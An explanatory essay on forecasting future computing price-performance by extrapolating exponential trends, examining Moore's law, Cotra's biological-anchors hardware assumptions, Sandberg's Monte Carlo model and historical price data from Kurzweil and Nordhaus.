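# Forecasting Computing Power by Assuming That Future Technologies Will Continue Exponential Growth

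## What does this forecasting method assume?

Forecasting computing power by assuming continued exponential growth is a way to estimate how much computing people will be able to afford decades from now. The forecaster measures how quickly computing became cheaper in the past and assumes that the same rate will continue, even past the point where engineers expect today's chips to stop improving. After that point, the forecast depends on a later technology, possibly one that nobody has built yet, to continue the trend. The method is common in writing about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI), where many other estimates depend on how much computing power the world will have.

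### The quantities and the trends

*Compute* means the amount of calculation available or used. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second.

Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys, measured either as speed per dollar of hardware or as total operations per dollar. For example, a chip that costs $10,000 and has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s provides 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. If it runs for four years at a third of its peak speed, it completes about 4 × 10²² operations, or 4 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that speed per dollar commonly leaves out running costs.

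Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. For example, tenfold growth in five years is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Steady growth makes a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, and the forecaster extends that line.

The best-known such trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, and that this number had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected the doubling to last at least ten more years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore’s Law*, counts only four real data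 points behind this forecast, but it held up. In 1975 Moore lengthened the expected doubling time to about two years.

More components do not by themselves make a computer faster or cheaper to run. For decades they brought these gains because of Dennard scaling, the regularity that smaller transistors used proportionally less power. Transistors give off heat, and a chip with ever more of them would eventually melt. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains that the scaling rules Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974 let engineers add more, smaller transistors without producing more heat per unit of area. That regularity ended around 2005. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but could no longer raise their speed as before, so they put several processors on one chip and turned to specialised designs. The most important of these for AI is the graphics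 processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple operations at the same time.

Nearly all processors today, including GPUs, use a silicon transistor technology called CMOS. Before integrated circuits, engineers built computers from relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors. Each of these basic ways of building a computer is a hardware paradigm, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) treats Moore's law as just the latest part of a longer curve that runs through them. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that, along that longer curve, the number of instructions per second that a dollar of hardware buys has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s.

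### What the forecast is for

Forecasters of AI often begin by estimating how much compute it would take to train a system with some ability, then ask when somebody could pay for it. *Transformative AI and Compute* splits the second question into the price of compute, the money a developer will spend, and algorithmic progress, meaning software improvements that achieve more with the same number of operations. The three multiply together. Price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, converts a future budget into a number of operations. At 10¹⁸ total operations per dollar, $1 billion buys 10²⁷ FLOP.

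Other estimates depend on the same number. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world could run. In one illustration, Shiller assumes that world capacity will be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2050, that a thousandth of it will go to such systems, and that each system will need 10¹⁸ FLOP for each second of its experience. Under these assumptions, 20,000 could run at once (Shiller writes "two thousand", an arithmetic error). If the capacity forecast is a hundred times too high, the number falls to 200.

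If price-performance rises tenfold every five years, it will rise by a factor of 10⁸, or a hundred million, between 2026 and 2066. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which are widely used Nvidia GPUs. At $26,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for the 2025 price, that many H100s would cost $39 billion. If the forecast is right, the same capacity will cost $390 in 2066.

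The inputs to this calculation are a starting price, a growth rate and a number of years, none of which describes the hardware. Nobody knows what the hardware of 2066 will be made of, but the forecaster can arrive at $390 without any view on it.

The method requires choosing a growth rate, and the choice greatly affects a forty-year forecast. When AI Impacts measured floating-point operations instead of instructions, the long-run rate fell to tenfold every 7.7 years, which gives a factor of about 160,000 by 2066. Rates measured over short periods vary even more. Epoch AI finds that the speed per dollar of AI chips sold grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. Over forty years, the slower rate gives a factor of about ten and the faster rate about a trillion.

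### Six claims in one assumption

A successor technology is one that would take over from CMOS as the main source of cheaper or faster computing. The continuation assumption is that successors will arrive in time, be adopted and keep the exponential trend going. It contains six separate claims:

1. A successor is physically possible.
2. It becomes practical before CMOS stalls.
3. Buyers adopt it.
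4. It starts at a level competitive with CMOS.
5. It then improves at a similar rate.
6. Its gains apply to the work that the forecast concerns.

The straight line reaches 10⁸ only if all six assumptions hold. To see how the line would change if any one of them failed, suppose that CMOS keeps pace until 2036, when a dollar buys 100 times as much computing power as in 2026, and then stops improving.

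If no successor is physically possible, the line levels off near 100, forming the S-shape of a logistic curve. It might still rise slowly for a while. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that once chip designs settle down, manufacturers can recover their development costs over longer production runs and charge less for the same chip. But the price cannot fall below the cost of making the chip.

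If a successor technology is possible but arrives late, computing power stays flat until it arrives, then grows at the old rate again. With a ten-year gap, the growth factor in 2066 is 10⁶ instead of 10⁸, and the forecast stays a hundred times too high in every later year unless the new technology improves faster than the old one did and catches up with the forecast.

If a new technology is not adopted, the record for the best laboratory device keeps rising, but the amount of computing that a dollar buys on the market does not. Brooks describes several unconventional computers that failed to gain adoption, including the Lisp Machine, the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation project. Conventional chips kept improving exponentially, soon overtook the new machines, and ran software that imitated their special features. These cases are only partly comparable to replacing the silicon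 transistor, because the machines were new ways of organising a computer and their competitor was still improving rapidly. CMOS would be easier to beat if it had stalled. Brooks also gives an exception, the GPU, which gained its market because ordinary processors could not draw video-game graphics fast enough, even while improving at the pace of Moore's law.

The successor's starting level also matters. If a successor works in 2036 but delivers a hundredth of the computing per dollar that CMOS does, most buyers will stay with CMOS. Even if the successor improves tenfold every five years, it will need a decade to catch up with a CMOS that has stopped improving, and it will never catch up with one that improves equally fast. If CMOS has stopped improving, the computing per dollar available on the market will stay flat for that decade, and nobody could tell from the curve alone that the successor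 hadn't simply been invented ten years late. A working prototype is therefore rather weak evidence that the trend will continue, even though it is good evidence that the technology is possible.

A slower rate of improvement bends the line. If a fully competitive successor takes over in 2036 and then gains a factor of ten every ten years, the remaining thirty years contribute a factor of 10³, for a total of 10⁵. There is no general reason for the new slope to match the old one. Brooks shows that the pace of Moore's law owed a lot to the geometry of printing flat circuits. To fit twice as many components into an area, each needs to shrink by only 29% in length and width. Over 25 doublings, the number of components on a chip grows 33 million times, while the manufacturing equipment has to become about 5,800 times more precise. This worked because a digital component only has to distinguish "on"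 from "off", so engineers could keep making it smaller and it would still do its job. A technology that improves in some other way might do so faster or slower, and the history of silicon is not much help in predicting which.

The last claim can fail even while the headline trend continues, and it already fails to some degree for chips on sale today. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that much AI work uses, doubled every 1.43 years. The 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations often need took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double in speed, and the rate at which data moves between the chip and its main memory took more than three. Over ten years, these rates would make 16-bit arithmetic about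 130 times faster but data transfer only about eight times faster. A program that spends its time waiting for data would therefore speed up only about eightfold. A successor technology could be much more uneven, with very large gains on one kind of problem and none on the kind the forecaster cares about.

### Extending a technology already in production

Moore's own forecasts did not depend on most of these claims, because they concerned a product that factories were already making. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), which revised his earlier forecast, attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly ways of wasting less of the chip's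 surface.

Moore then considered how much further each cause could go. Chips could keep growing as long as manufacturers reduced the density of defects, and no fundamental limit prevented that. Lines could also become finer. Researchers had already made individual devices smaller than a micrometre, and reaching that scale would yield at least as large a gain as the previous fifteen years had. Cleverness was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four left. Without its contribution, the doubling time slowed to about two years.

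An extrapolation like this can be wrong, but anyone who doubts it can examine the defects and line widths. When the successor technology is unnamed, there is nothing equivalent to examine, so the past rate of growth is the only evidence for the forecast.

Many forecasts start from existing technology and shift to assuming future technology without marking the change. Shiller projects world computing capacity to 2050 from current chip production, fabrication trends and expected gains in efficiency. The projection for the next few years relies on products already in factories or on order, but by the 2040s it depends on processes that no factory runs yet. Shiller acknowledges that the later years are less certain, writing that current trends should carry to 2030 "without too much doubt" and that things get murkier after that.

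### Better hardware and bigger budgets

Most of the growth in the compute that AI developers use has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that the amount of computing each dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year. This is close to the 1.49-fold annual growth since 2023 that Epoch AI measures directly in AI chips' speed per dollar, though the periods and definitions differ. Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute. A forecaster who extended the fivefold rate as if it measured hardware progress would mostly be assuming that investors will keep paying more.

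Budgets also reach a limit much sooner. If the cost of a training run started at $1 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year, it would pass $300 billion within five years. That is roughly 1% of the annual output of the United States, which *Transformative AI and Compute* mentions as an upper estimate for what a country might devote to such a project. Beyond that point, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. At 3% annual growth, the budget would slightly more than triple in forty years, whereas the forecast attributes a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power to hardware.

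## How is the forecast calculated?

The simplest version of the forecast is a single formula:

P(t) = P₀ · 2^(t/d)

P(t) is price-performance after t years, P₀ is price-performance at the start, and d is the doubling time in years. The exponent, t/d, is the number of doublings. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations today and d is 2.5 years, price-performance will double four times in ten years, and a dollar will buy 16 times as much, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula also works for speed per dollar of hardware, as long as P₀ and P(t) use the same measure. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 times as long as a doubling, which is 8.3 years in this example.

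Forecasters of AI usually want a date, so they solve for t. If a project needs C operations and has B dollars to spend, it becomes affordable when P(t) · B = C. The wait in years is

t = d · log₂(C / (P₀ · B))

Suppose a system needs 10³⁰ operations (C), the budget is $1 billion, and a dollar now buys 10¹⁸ operations. Price-performance has to rise a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. That takes 25 years if the doubling time, d, is 2.5 years, and 35 years if it is 3.5. Needing ten times as many operations adds only 8 to 12 years, because the wait depends on the logarithm of C. But the wait is proportional to d, so raising d from 2.5 to 3.5 years makes it 40% longer.

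### Slower growth and late growth

Over fifty years, a modest change in the doubling time has a very large effect on the amount of computing:

| Assumption | Doublings in 50 years | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 20 | 1,050,000 |
| No growth for ten years, then doubling every 2.5 years | 16 | 65,500 |
| Doubling every 3.5 years | 14.3 | 20,000 |

The ten-year pause reduces the forecast by a factor of 2^(10/2.5), or 16. Adding one year to the doubling time reduces it by a factor of 52, so a slightly optimistic growth rate has a larger effect here than a decade without progress. The two effects are equal in a 35-year forecast, and the pause has the larger effect in shorter ones. In longer forecasts, the pause still reduces the result by a factor of 16, while the reduction from the slower rate keeps growing and reaches a factor of about 2,800 after a century.

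Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* reviews how well-known futurists' predictions turned out. It argues that people who extrapolate exponentials should be much less certain than they usually are, because either a small lasting change in the rate or a badly timed break in the trend can make the forecast wrong.

### A curve with a ceiling

The exponential formula has no upper limit. A forecaster who expects growth to level off can use a logistic curve instead:

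P(t) = K / (1 + (K/P₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

K is the ceiling, the highest price-performance that the technology will ever reach. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that d is the doubling time only while P is far below K. As P approaches K, growth slows and then stops.

If both curves start at 1 with a doubling time of 2.5 years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of one million, the logistic curve reaches 4,079 after thirty years and the exponential reaches 4,096. After fifty years the logistic curve is at about half the exponential's value. After eighty years it has almost levelled off at one million, while the exponential has passed four billion.

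Thirty years of data would therefore barely help a forecaster choose between the two curves, because they differ by 0.4% at that point, far less than the ordinary scatter in computer prices. Until growth has visibly slowed, the data contain hardly any information about the ceiling, K, so a forecaster has to estimate it from physics or engineering, or guess.

### Choosing a past rate

Forecasters can at least measure the doubling time, although different years and different hardware give different answers.

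AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which used prices up to 2017, found that the speed per dollar of the cheapest hardware was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It had risen tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covered only GPUs, found faster growth. Speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across the whole dataset, every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time.

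At the optimistic end, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve from the early twentieth century onward whose doubling time keeps getting shorter and is now about 0.93 years. The table shows the growth each rate would produce if it stayed constant for fifty years, though a super-exponential curve would end up higher.

| Measurement of speed per dollar | Doubling time (years) | Growth over 50 years |
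|---|---|---|
| *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth*, current rate | 0.93 | 10¹⁶ |
| AI Impacts, earlier quarter-century | 1.2 | 3 × 10¹² |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2.07 | 19 million |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.5 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI, top GPUs | 2.95 | 130,000 |
| AI Impacts, recent trend to 2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 100,000 to 1,300 |

This kind of forecast uses speed per dollar, so figures for chip speed have to be adjusted for rising chip prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled roughly every 5.03 years. Subtracting price doublings per year from speed doublings per year gives the yearly doublings in speed per dollar. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, so its speed per dollar doubled 1/1.43 − 1/5.03 = 0.50 times a year, or once every 2.0 years. The same calculation gives a doubling time of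 2.5 years for 32-bit arithmetic and anywhere from 3.5 to 15 years for 64-bit arithmetic.

### Cotra's hardware forecast

The best-known AI forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the approach treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which turns a question about AI into a question about a number of FLOP.

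Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. The estimate is based on six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". The lowest is the amount of computation a human brain performs during childhood, and the highest is the amount that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The other four are estimates of how much training a model would need if it were comparable in size to the brain or the genome. Cotra weighted the six and combined them into one probability distribution, which gives non-negligible probability to anything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

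According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra forecast when each amount of computing power would become affordable by using logistic curves for prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The hardware curve shows total operations per dollar, assuming a chip runs at about a third of its peak speed. The price of an operation halves every 2.5 years, and the improvement levels off by 2100 after six orders of magnitude, half of what the industry had achieved in the sixty years before the forecast.

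For roughly the first twenty years, Cotra listed where the gains could come from:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs for deep learning, such as low-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread development costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
| Economies of scale, more specialisation and more intense optimisation | 2 |
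| All five multiplied | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in twenty years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the forecast's rate, which would give a 256-fold gain. Two of the listed factors, worth fourfold together, depend on slower technical progress. Buyers keep a chip longer only when the next one is not much better. These savings can follow the gains from better transistors and designs but can't easily happen at the same time, so the full 144-fold gain requires progress to be fast and then slow within the same twenty years.

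The list also covers only a small part of the forecast, a factor of 144 out of a million. The remaining factor of about 7,000, or nearly two-thirds of the six orders of magnitude, has no equivalent list, so one has to assume that some later technology will provide it.

### Why 2.5 years?

Cotra knew that a doubling time of 2.5 years was faster than the recent trend, and Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes the reasoning. Cotra described Moore's law as a doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but from about 2008 to 2018 effective FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years. Cotra thought the recent trend was probably more informative and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in silicon manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer, through more than one change of hardware paradigm, and Cotra did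 not think it made sense to extend ten slow years over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also pointed out that Nvidia's new A100 GPU was a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100, which might fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

Barnett found the argument from the older trend weak and the argument from the A100 particularly weak. A single new chip is indeed poor evidence about the next fifty years. Against the older trend, Barnett argued that it is hard to imagine engineers suddenly finding a much faster paradigm just after a decade in which progress slowed, and with physical limits getting closer. Barnett took 3.5 years as the recent halving time, from an estimate by the research organisation Median Group, and expected it to stay at three to four years or lengthen. Barnett gave a 20% chance that progress would robustly speed up over the next twenty years and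 then keep that pace for another thirty, which left about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

One commenter on Barnett's post objected that the price of computing in general was the wrong thing to measure. Specialised chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better networking could make the compute that AI developers buy improve faster than the average, at least for ten years or so. The GPU data supports this, since Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.5 years for all GPUs matches Cotra's, and its doubling time for machine-learning GPUs is shorter. But the commenter did not expect specialisation to speed up the trend permanently, and Cotra also lists it as only a limited contributor. A good match between the forecast and the data in the early years is therefore weak evidence about the rate after 2040, when those gains may have run out.

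Cotra and Barnett mostly disagree about how to interpret a change in the rate of progress. If the slowdown after 2008 was another dip in a century-long trend, it makes sense to average over it, which gives a rate close to Cotra's. But if silicon was starting to reach its limits, the faster growth of earlier decades came from a technology that won't be able to sustain it. The price data alone cannot settle this, because prices up to 2020 would have been the same in either case.

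### Does the model just restate Moore's law?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) summarises a broader objection by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The biological comparisons would then have little effect on the conclusion.

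Nostalgebraist changed only the hardware forecast in Cotra's model. With Cotra's full hardware forecast, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78%. It fell to 52% when hardware improved only about 900-fold, and was still 34% with no improvement over 2020 computers.

These results follow from the width of the distribution for the compute requirement. The requirement could be anywhere across more than twenty orders of magnitude, so each tenfold gain in computing covers only a small part of that range. In nostalgebraist's test, each tenfold gain added very roughly six or seven percentage points. Of the 78 points in the result for 2100, 44 come from better hardware and 34 from bigger budgets and better algorithms, so "Mostly Moore's law" is a fair description of slightly more than half of the result.

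Comparing the sizes of the inputs leads to a similar conclusion. *Transformative AI and Compute* estimates that the most expensive training run in a published paper at the time cost about $1 million. Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, which was about $200 billion for the United States in 2020, more than five orders of magnitude higher. Algorithmic progress could add another one to five orders of magnitude. Hardware adds six, which is between a third and a half of the total.

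The halving time accounts for much less of the uncertainty in the early years. Between 2020 and 2030, compute becomes 16 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, and about 7 times cheaper if it halves every 3.5 years. This difference of about a factor of two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the requirement, which spans a factor of 10²⁶.

Alexander's reply to nostalgebraist depends on this difference between early and late dates. Alexander argues that the model was useful if one granted its many background assumptions, such as that Moore's law would continue and that no meteor would hit the Earth first. AI also now seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption that it would continue "didn't end up mattering very much". Algorithmic progress was the input that did matter, and nostalgebraist had criticised the forecast of it almost in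 passing.

The comparison with a meteor is not convincing, because the model can run without an estimate of meteor risk, and any reasonable estimate would barely change the answer. Cotra had to choose a value for hardware progress, and setting it to zero removes more than half of the probability that AI arrives by 2100. Alexander's second point is stronger, but it concerns when AI will arrive. It doesn't support a forecast of how much computing power there will be in 2070, which depends on the later decades of hardware growth.

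It also does not justify a conclusion that some readers drew from the report. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, wrote that compute would probably become so plentiful this century that even extreme requirements, such as the evolution anchor, would be affordable. He presented this as depending on fewer of the report's estimates. Barnett replied that it depended mainly on one of them, the fast fall in the price of computing. Under the conservative assumptions in Cotra's own sensitivity analysis, the world does not come close to being able to afford the evolution anchor by 2100. Nostalgebraist's objection is right about claims like Karnofsky's.

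### Single numbers and distributions

Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra gave the compute requirement a probability distribution but gave hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress one value each. The report's final distribution, with a median of about 2052, therefore does not account for uncertainty in those three. Cotra did warn that these numbers were much more tentative than the rest, and published a spreadsheet so that readers could substitute their own. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later made the same criticism, which Alexander quotes with approval.

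A single number can leave out much of a forecast, as Barnett's odds show. Suppose price-performance has a 20% chance of doubling every 2.5 years for fifty years and an 80% chance of doubling every 3.5 years. The median outcome is then a 20,000-fold gain, but the average is about 226,000-fold because the gain in the unlikely fast case is so much larger. A forecaster who wants the most typical outcome and one who wants the expected amount of computing should therefore give numbers that differ by a factor of eleven, even if they agree on the odds.

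Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that adding uncertainty widens the distribution, making both early and late dates more likely, so Barnett's argument should also increase the chance of transformative AI by 2030. Barnett also expects slower hardware progress, which makes the dates later overall.

Using other people's input values can change the result considerably. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. With the superforecasters' figures for some of the inputs, including hardware prices and spending, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With Cotra's own figures, the chance passes 50% in the early 2050s. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75% chance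 by 2070. Most of that disagreement must therefore lie outside the inputs they supplied, perhaps in the compute requirement or in the assumption that compute is what limits transformative AI.

### Sandberg's simulation

A model that treats hardware progress as uncertain already existed when Cotra wrote. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimated when it might become possible to scan a human brain and run a working simulation of it on a computer. The model drew each uncertain input at random, calculated the result, and repeated this for 100,000 scenarios, so the spread of the results reflected the uncertainty in the inputs.

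To generate a future for computing in each scenario, Sandberg randomly sampled data points from a historical dataset of computer performance per dollar, drawing as many points as the dataset contained. The same point could be drawn more than once, so a typical sample includes some machines several times and leaves others out. Sandberg then fitted an S-shaped curve to the sample. Each sample gives a curve with a somewhat different growth rate and ceiling.

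For each scenario, Sandberg also drew at random how detailed the brain simulation would have to be, which determines the operations per second required, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Hardware becomes sufficient in the year when the curve's computing power per dollar, multiplied by the budget, reaches the requirement. Sandberg drew separate dates for brain scanning and for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Brain emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Hardware was the last of these to be ready in 56% of scenarios.

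Sandberg states that the model considers only overall abilities, not whether engineers achieve them with exotic computing or by some other means. The calculation assumes continued exponential growth and doesn't specify the technologies behind it, but each scenario has a ceiling.

Sandberg used data from Koh and Magee (2006) for the main results and from Nordhaus (2001) for a comparison. The Koh and Magee data are in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while the Nordhaus data are in MSOPS (millions of "standard operations" per second), a unit that combines several measures of performance. So the medians in the table are not directly comparable, but the widths of the ranges are, because changing the unit would multiply both ends of a range by the same factor.

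| Dataset | Median in 2100 | 90% range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS per dollar | 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 37 orders of magnitude |
| Nordhaus | 6.4 × 10⁸ MSOPS per dollar | 77,000 to 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 14 orders of magnitude |

A range of 37 orders of magnitude gives little information about future computing power. Its top end is also physically implausible, since a dollar would have to buy roughly 300 kilograms of computer running at the limit Sandberg cites, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The ranges are this wide because the data comes from a period before computing had levelled off, so small changes in the sample greatly change the fitted ceiling. The width also depends on the dataset. Nordhaus's data alone gives a range 23 orders of magnitude narrower, but a forecaster who used only that data would know no more about the hardware of 2100.

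The dates vary much less than the amounts of computing. With Koh and Magee's data, the median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064, and half of the arrivals fell between 2053 and 2080. With Nordhaus's data, the median was 2059. These medians exclude scenarios in which hardware levels off before it is good enough, which were 20% of the total with Koh and Magee's data and 51% with Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's data is therefore more pessimistic overall, despite its earlier median. If the excluded scenarios are counted as "never", the median for Koh and Magee's data moves to the early 2070s, and Nordhaus's data has no median date because more than half of its scenarios never reach brain emulation.

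### Why removing the ceiling delayed the forecast

Sandberg also tried a pure exponential, because a rich enough civilisation might keep buying more computing even if its price stopped falling as an S-curve implies. This moved the median date for brain emulation from 2064 to 2115, with half of the arrivals between 2101 and 2129. The delay is surprising, since an exponential eventually passes every finite level.

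The reason is the growth rate in the middle of the century. An exponential has a single growth rate, so the fitted rate fell between those of the slow and fast periods in the data, close to the long-run average. Sandberg's S-curve could also fit the speed-up in the data after 2000, because it is S-shaped on a logarithmic chart, which means its percentage growth rate rises, peaks and then falls as the curve levels off. The logistic formula given earlier could not have fitted the speed-up, because its percentage growth rate only falls.

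Suppose that price-performance doubled every three years on average over the whole record, but every 18 months towards the end. Another million-fold increase would take sixty years at the average rate and thirty at the recent rate, provided that growth did not level off first. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the S-curve rose high enough before levelling off, so its faster growth mattered more than its ceiling. The 2064 median excludes 20% of scenarios, including those in which the S-curve fell short, but counting them explains only about eight of the fifty-one years between the two dates.

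Sandberg could have forecast faster growth by splitting the data at a chosen year and fitting a separate rate to the later part, but warned that this gives the forecaster too much freedom. If the split comes near the end of the data, nearly any future rate can be made to fit. Cotra had the same freedom in choosing a doubling time of 2.5 years, which was a compromise between the rates before and after the mid-2000s.

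## Does the history of computing support it?

Cotra gave weight to the older, faster trend partly because it had continued through more than one change of hardware paradigm. Many long-range forecasts depend on the same observation. Computing kept getting cheaper even though engineers replaced its basic technology several times, so these forecasters expect the same when silicon transistors stop improving.

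### The argument from past replacements

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Together they form a curve that rises faster than an exponential. Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

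In this account, each technology follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, another takes over, and together they form a single curve that keeps rising. Kurzweil counts four such replacements and gives two reasons to expect a fifth. First, in a talk published by Edge, an online magazine about science and ideas, Kurzweil argues that research on a replacement intensifies once people can see the end of the current technology coming. Second, engineers use existing computers to design better ones.

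Kurzweil turns the feedback into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially and speeds up learning, so that dW/dt = bNV, then the growth rate itself rises exponentially. In the version Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, the doubling time was about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and would be about eight months in 2050.

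The result depends on the assumption that each addition to knowledge raises computing power by as much as the last one did. Kurzweil considers this conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. But if good ideas get harder to find, and computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, then computing power would grow linearly under constant spending. The model also contains nothing about what computers are made of, so it can't be evidence that a replacement for silicon is possible.

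Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue more modestly in *Whole Brain Emulation* that the eventual replacement of today's technology is no strong reason to expect the trend in computing to break. Both memory and processors have improved fairly steadily through several changes of basic principle. Companies with a large stake in continued growth will also spend heavily to close any gap.

Sandberg and Bostrom think growth is more likely to end because of the market. People replace their computers often, partly because new programs waste more of the machine's capacity. If hardware improved more slowly, programmers would have a reason to write efficient code, customers would keep their machines for longer, and chipmakers would earn less money to develop the next generation of chips. Rising factory costs and longer development times could also weaken this cycle of sales and investment.

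The history of computing is good evidence against the view that growth must end with silicon. It gives much weaker support for any particular growth rate after silicon, and the forecasts depend on such a rate.

### What the price data show

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), is the most careful long record. It covers 253 devices and estimates the cost of a computation, including the cost of owning and running the machine. That cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

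Nearly all of the fall came after a sharp break in the trend. Nordhaus used a statistical test to date the break to 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Sandberg and Bostrom used an earlier version of his data, from *The Progress of Computing* (2001), and placed the break around 1940. They found that computing per dollar barely changed before the break and rose tenfold every 5.6 years afterwards. They found the same growth rate in John McCallum's dataset. This agreement gives less independent support to Nordhaus's 2007 version, which takes many of its later figures from McCallum.

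The break is a problem for Kurzweil's account. If computing per dollar had doubled every three years, it would have risen about ten-thousandfold between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus's fitted rates give a rise of about twelvefold, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945, but estimates for early machines differ by at most a factor of three, which is far too little to explain the disagreement. The choice of machines may explain more. Kurzweil plotted famous machines, which were often the best of their time, while Nordhaus's data include ordinary office calculators.

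If Nordhaus is right, relays came into use before the exponential trend began, and vacuum tubes arrived just as it was beginning. Only two of Kurzweil's four replacements, the switch to transistors and the switch to integrated circuits, would then have happened during the trend.

Those two went smoothly, as the growth rates by decade show:

| Period | Technologies in Nordhaus's data | Years for a tenfold fall in price |
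|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical, electromechanical, relays, first vacuum tubes | No measurable fall |
| 1945–1955 | Mainly vacuum tubes | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 3.8 |

Computing improved most slowly in a decade when no paradigm was ending. Integrated circuits were still young then and later improved faster than ever. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

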